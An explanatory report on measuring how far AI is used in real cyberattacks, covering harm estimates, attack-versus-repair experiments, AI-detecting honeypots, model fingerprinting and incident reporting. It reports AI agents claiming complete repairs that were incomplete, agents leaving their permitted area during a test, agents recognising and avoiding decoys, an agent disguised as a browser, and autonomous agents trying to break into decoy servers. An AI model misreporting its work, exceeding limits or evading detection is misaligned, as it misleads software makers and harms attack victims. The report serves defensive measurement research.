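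Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. A computer then picked a value for each factor from these ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times to produce a range of possible yearly harm. For the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million, with a 90 percent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

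The similarity between the $103 million and the earlier $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the earlier figure comes from multiplying single best guesses and the later one is the peak of a very lopsided range. The human experts also predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The model is weakest on limits unrelated to hacking. Murray and colleagues linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, which might indicate how well a gang could encrypt its victims' files. They acknowledged that neither benchmark was a good fit. An AI model simulating experts predicted that police attention and limited infrastructure would hold down the number of attempts, but its predictions aren't evidence of how criminals behave.

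Anterola and colleagues adapted the method in July 2026. By then, AI systems could solve about 93 percent of Cybench, so the researchers instead used complete runs on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. They also started from the estimated cost of all cybercrime, $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues calculated that keeping the additional harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have if the model were on public sale. This implies that public sale would cause about $67 billion of additional harm a year, or between $13 billion and $133 billion across the range of starting costs. They chose the calculation's other inputs as illustrations, so these figures depend on their assumptions and are not a forecast.

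### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Damage also depends on how defenders use AI, since a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. That total counts discoveries rather than fixes. The Linux kernel project counted more than a thousand patches in a month, but its count does not separate out AI's contribution, so neither figure shows how many flaws defenders fixed with AI.

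The October 2026 experiment in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI repairs software as well as it attacks it. Seven AI systems tried both to exploit and to repair flaws in five software environments. The flaws had no public description or fix, so the systems could not look up an answer. Some were real vulnerabilities that the researchers had privately reported but that remained unpatched. A repair had to stop the attack without breaking the software.

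| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three, but the two are scored on different criteria, so the size of each gap means little. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at repair than at attack. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, whereas the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The older model repaired more flaws than it exploited, but that difference could be due to chance.

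Heldt and colleagues also tested whether repairs withstood further attacks. In 92 of 524 test periods (18 percent), another exploit worked after the original had stopped working, although some of these tests involved unfinished repairs. In a separate experiment, AI attackers and defenders took turns, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had first changed the code.

The 115 attacker wins include any rounds in which the repair broke the software, so they do not show that attackers defeated 115 sound repairs. The attacker could also read the defender's changes before responding, and because the rounds continued earlier sessions, one weak defence could lead to several losses. Still, the agents were poor judges of their own repairs. In 9 of the 12 cases with nonpublic flaws where an agent claimed a complete repair, the repair did not earn full marks. A software maker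 that relied on such claims could release a patch that left customers exposed.

Britain's NCSC expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term. Patching delays are one reason to expect this. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, but a software maker has to test a patch before releasing it, and customers then have to install it, which often takes weeks. AI may help the maker write the patch in an hour, but customers are still exposed until they install it.

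Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage because one good patch can protect every customer who installs it. Old products whose makers no longer issue updates do not benefit from this, however good AI becomes at finding their flaws.

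## Measurements that could separate the explanations

Each explanation for the gap between laboratory tests and reported attacks predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Attacks go unseen | Decoys inside ordinary companies catch many AI-run intrusions that the companies had not noticed |
| AI use goes unrecognised | Fresh reviews find AI in many old cases that investigators had recorded as ordinary attacks |
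| Attackers are slow to take up AI | Agents succeed in authorised attacks on ordinary companies, but careful checks find few real attackers using them |
| Tests overstate what AI can do | Agents that solve cyber ranges fail in authorised attacks on live networks |
| Other limits hold down the damage | AI-run break-ins rise sharply, but ransom payments, thefts and outages do not |

If attackers rarely use AI, they may be slow to adopt it, or they may have tried it and found that it worked badly. Only successful AI-assisted attacks on live networks would rule out the second explanation. Uplift trials, tests with active defenders and quantitative risk models also help, but none of them involves observing real attackers.

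### Blind labelling tests

Researchers could collect logs of practice attacks by people and by AI agents, remove anything that gives the answer away, and ask investigators to label each attack as human or AI. This would measure how often investigators recognise AI attacks and how often they mistake human attacks for AI ones.

The test would take fairly little work because some experiments, such as Yu and colleagues', already produce suitable logs. Some of the human attacks should use ordinary scripts, or investigators could score well by labelling every fast attack as AI.

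Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* shows why speed is a poor guide to AI's role in an attack. In an intrusion that used this AI platform, the victim's cloud logs recorded 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. A language model does not choose actions one by one that fast, so a conventional program probably sent the requests. The timing cannot show whether a person or a model wrote that program.

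*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Trace that identifies the AI model behind an attack from the commands run on a decoy machine. Choosing among seven models, Trace named the right model family in 98 percent of sessions. Because all the options were AI models, this result does not show how often Trace would mistake a person for one.

A small test of how well investigators identify AI-run attacks could mislead. If they mislabel none of 100 human attacks as AI-run, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Suppose they then examine 1,000 real intrusions, of which AI ran 20, and recognise 80 percent of those 20. At a 3 percent false-alarm rate, they would correctly label 16 attacks as AI-run but also mislabel about 29 human ones.

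Real attackers also disguise themselves. Bots posing as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one online marketplace to try stolen passwords, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Elsewhere, a real AI agent posed as a desktop browser. Investigators would probably do better in a test without such disguises than in real incidents.

### A fresh look at closed cases

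An incident-response firm could draw a random sample of its closed cases and ask new reviewers to look for signs that the attackers used AI. The sample needs to be random because firms tend to publish their most unusual cases.

Suppose the reviewers find AI in 60 of 400 cases, and the original investigators had noted it in only 6 of those 60 (all figures here are invented). That would give estimates for two factors in the chain from attacks to reports. AI's share of the cases would be 15 percent, give or take 3.5 points, and the chance that investigators recognised it would be 10 percent. If the reviewers instead found AI in only eight cases, and the original investigators had noted it in six of them, unrecognised AI would explain little of the gap.

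A blind labelling test would make these estimates more accurate. If reviewers in the test recognised 80 percent of AI attacks and wrongly flagged 5 percent of human ones, an estimated AI share of 15 percent would be corrected to (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 13 percent.

The sample should include cases from the spring of 2026, before ARTEX came out. These could show whether attackers were already using agents that left less familiar traces. Reviewers should not know each case's date or original conclusion, because a reviewer who knows an attack happened in October 2026 may expect to find ARTEX.

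The data for such a review exists. Elastic Security Labs reconstructed its case from cloud logs covering 16 days, four accounts and eight user identities, then wrote two detection rules that other investigators could run on old logs. If each case took an analyst two days at $1,000 a day, reviewing 400 cases would cost $800,000.

Getting clients' permission might be harder than finding the money. Many old logs will be incomplete, which would make AI use look rarer than it was. The review would miss attacks that nobody discovered and most AI help with preparation, such as writing a phishing email. Companies that hire incident responders are also probably richer than the average victim.

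### Decoys that test for AI

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks worth attacking. It has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added two tests for whether a visitor is an AI. The decoy shows each visitor text with hidden instructions. A language model may follow them, but a simple bot can't and a person probably wouldn't. The decoy also times the replies, because a model answers much faster than a person.

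By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen passed the first of two tests and were classed as potential AI agents. Three of those also passed the second and were classed as confirmed agents. A report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) gives a later total of more than 21 million interactions, with both counts unchanged.

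The 14 attempts may represent fewer than 14 attackers, because they came from seven internet addresses, and two neighbouring addresses made six of them. But the total of 16.6 million also counts attempts, and a single address made 156,368 of those, so the share of attackers who used AI was higher than the share of attempts that did.

These results are evidence that fully autonomous agents were rare among indiscriminate attackers until early 2026. They provide little information about attackers who choose their victims carefully, or about people who use AI for only part of an attack. The decoy also misses agents that ignore its instructions. If, hypothetically, only one agent in 20 obeyed them, the 14 detections would imply about 280 attempts, still a tiny share of the total.

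The same decoy could help show whether AI-run attacks really rose in the autumn of 2026, because its tests do not depend on investigators having heard of ARTEX. It would also count only visitors that try to break in, unlike the internet scans reported by The Hacker News, which count ARTEX consoles regardless of who runs them. But newer models may be better at ignoring hidden instructions, so the decoy could record fewer agents even if the number of agents grew.

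#### Amazon's decoy network

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a much larger decoy network, MadPot. In December 2026, the company described an agent that had tried to break into one of its decoys with almost no human help (Boero, 2026, *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*). The decoy offered a fake tool for obtaining cloud credentials. The agent began testing the tool within ten seconds and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes (林, 2026, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*). It tried five ways of moving the decoy's data out, switching whenever one failed.

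A person with prepared commands could also act every eight seconds. The intruder's quick choice of an unfamiliar tool and its changes of method are better evidence of AI, but Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, said only that the intruder was probably an AI.

AWS also saw attempts to exploit AI software rise ninefold, from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Ordinary bots can make these attempts too, so the rise does not show that attacks by AI grew as much.

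#### Identifying the model

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that reveal which model is attacking. One decoy requires the visitor to write a short explanation before it can obtain credentials, and models differ in how they word it. Other decoys reveal the software around the model. For example, some agent software masks passwords before its model sees them, so an agent that later tries to log in with a masked password shows that it runs on that software.

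The decoys identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time, and the right software from four candidates 92 percent of the time. Models told to give a false name still left clues in their writing. This could help identify open-weight models, whose use no provider can observe. But the writing test picks the closest match from a fixed list of models, so it could mislabel a human visitor as one of them.

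Some decoys can capture an attacker's AI session directly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes fake AI servers that attackers tried to use as free computing power. One attacker accidentally sent a live session with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a decoy, exposing a scanner the attacker was using to find more AI servers. Evidence like this leaves little doubt that an attacker used AI, but it covers only attackers who steal computing power or make a similar mistake.

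#### Costs and blind spots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that Palisade's decoy cost about $8,000 to set up and costs about $2,000 a year to run. They estimate that MadPot, which has tens of thousands of sensors, costs $11 million to $30 million a year.

Agents may learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised 97 percent of a set of open-source decoys when it had specific clues to look for, and 19 percent without them. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes agents that screen targets before connecting and leave if a machine later looks suspicious. If this became common, decoys would undercount the best agents most. For now, agents often fall for decoys. In *Honeyval* (2026), decoys that used a language model to generate their replies largely fooled the attacking agents and usually cost less to run than the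 agents did.

Fake passwords hidden in companies' files raise an alarm when somebody tries them, so they can show how many intruders are already inside, which decoys on the open internet cannot. Grafana Labs, a software company, caught a real attacker this way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that such decoys cost $1,200 a year per company, so covering 500 randomly chosen companies would cost about $600,000 a year. Each alarm would still need an investigation to find out whether AI was involved.

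### Authorised attacks on live networks

Test attacks on real, defended networks would be the most direct check on laboratory scores. The university test by Lin and colleagues came close to this, but the IT staff let flagged actions through. In a more realistic test, agents and professionals would start outside the network and try to reach a harmless target, such as a marked file. The security team would not know about the test and would respond as usual.

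The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires certain financial firms to have testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. Adding AI agents to some of these exercises would be cheaper than building a new programme, though banks are much better defended than most victims.

A live test could give different results from AISI's ranges, which skip the break-in. Research by the security firms Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, reported in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026), found that AI attacks were strongest at breaking in and weaker at later stages. A live test should therefore score the break-in separately from the later stages.

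Judging by the Zero Energy runs, computing would be cheap, but a specialist would have to watch the agent and stop it if it left the permitted area, as agents did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. This supervision could make the agents look weaker than they are, because a criminal would not stop them at the same points.

Few companies are likely to agree to a test, and those that do may have unusually good security. Even with randomly chosen companies, a small test would leave much uncertainty. If agents reached the target at 6 of 20 companies, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent.

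### Estimating the unseen total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method can estimate how many attacks are missing from two lists. Suppose that list A has 120 AI-run attacks, list B has 80, and 24 attacks are on both (invented figures). List A therefore contains 30 percent of the attacks on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all attacks, list A contains about 30 percent of those too, and the total is 120 / 0.30, or 400. As a formula:

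total = attacks on A × attacks on B / attacks on both = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two lists contain 176 different attacks between them, so an estimated 224 are on neither. Because only 24 attacks appear on both lists, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 280 to 520.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more or less likely to be on the other. If the compiler of list B also copies 20 entries from list A, list B grows to 100 attacks and the overlap to 44. The extra overlap makes list A look more complete than it is, so the estimated total falls to 120 × 100 / 44, or about 273.

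The estimate also falls if both lists over-represent famous victims, because the same attacks are then likely to appear on both. It rises if analysts miss that two entries describe the same attack, which can happen when one list names the victim and the other names only the attacker. Missing half of the 24 matches would double the estimate to 800.

Existing public databases are poorly suited to this method. *AI Hacking Incidents*, for example, takes some of its entries from another incident database. A better pair would be a provider's private list of misused accounts and a government agency's list of victims, as long as neither had warned the other about the attacks. The estimate would still leave out attacks that could never appear on one of the lists, such as those that used an open-weight model.

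### Linking providers' and victims' records

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Matching the times and network addresses in AI companies' logs with those in victims' logs could show what the AI contributed and what damage followed.

Parts of such a system exist. Guru and colleagues worked with Verizon to include some of Anthropic's misuse findings in Verizon's 2026 breach report, though publishing results together does not require matching individual attacks. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement to share threat information among the six members of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Many AI developers also have voluntary channels to the US government.

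Meserole, who runs the forum, argues that strengthening these channels would be faster than creating new institutions. Mittelsteadt et al. and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* both propose a new Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine signals from AI companies, cloud providers and others. Strengthening existing channels may stop attacks sooner, but the forum's channel is private, so outside researchers cannot use it to measure how common AI attacks are.

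The main difficulties are likely to be legal. Attackers' conversations with a model may contain victims' private data, and companies want to know what competition law lets them share. Entries in a shared database would also increase whenever another company joined, which could be mistaken for an increase in attacks. Analysts would need to track a fixed group of contributors separately.

### What incident-reporting rules ask

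Mandatory reports could provide evidence from victims who would never speak publicly. The main American, British and European laws on reporting cyber incidents require reports to describe what happened but, as adopted, do not specifically require them to say whether the attacker used AI.

| Law or form | Most relevant question |
|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Vulnerabilities exploited and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures |
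| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The incident's nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations (2018) | The incident's nature and impact |
| EU NIS2 Directive (2022), Article 23 | The type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |

Agencies can add questions to their forms without changing the law, so current forms may include questions that these texts do not mention. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it does not require victims to look for signs that AI was used.

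Victims could mention AI in most of these reports, but when they don't, readers cannot tell whether investigators found no AI use or never looked. A more useful form would have fields for whether anyone looked, what they found and what the evidence was. Suppose that 1,000 victims file reports, 200 of them looked for AI use, and 50 of those found it. The share would be 5 percent of all victims but 25 percent of those who looked. The 25 percent figure could be too high if victims mostly looked when they already suspected AI.

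Adding the question would take very little work. It belongs in a later report rather than the first notice, which is often due within 72 hours. NIS2 already requires a final report, normally within a month of the main notification.

### Forecasts scored later

Explanations that fit past data equally well can lead to different predictions, so forecasts recorded in advance can help separate them. Researchers have recorded forecasts of AI ability. Meserole cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93 percent.

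Official forecasts of attacks are harder to score. Richard Horne warned of an unprecedented rise but gave no number or deadline. The NCSC's earlier forecast about attacks on unpatched systems did have a date, 2027, but the agency has not published a count showing how much of any increase came from AI.

A better question is whether the NCSC will record more than 160 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2027, twice the latest total. Someone who thinks attackers have just been slow might give this a 60 percent chance, while someone who thinks other limits hold down the damage might give it 20 percent. A standard score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the total exceeds 160 and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

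| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Forecasts like these are very easy to collect, but the answers to one question would be weak evidence because the British total varies widely from year to year. Forecasters would need many questions about different countries and kinds of harm, with definitions that stay fixed. Warnings can also persuade companies to patch and so prevent the attacks they predict, which would make a reasonable forecast look wrong.

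### The best value for money

Re-examining a random sample of closed cases would probably be the most informative measurement for its cost, provided that a blind labelling test came first. Together, the test and the review would estimate how many known attacks used AI and how often investigators missed it, which would help to distinguish unrecognised AI use from slow adoption by attackers. The review could use logs that firms already hold. It could also cover the months before ARTEX, which a new decoy cannot do.

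Decoys like Palisade's are far cheaper, but they mostly attract indiscriminate attackers and detect only autonomous agents. Authorised attacks on live networks would test AI's ability better, but they would not show whether criminals use AI.

The result of the review would also help decide what to measure next. If AI turned up in only 2 percent of cases, the next step would be to put decoys inside ordinary companies to check whether AI-run attacks were going entirely undetected. If it turned up in 30 percent, researchers could compare losses in cases with and without AI to see whether AI was making attacks more damaging.
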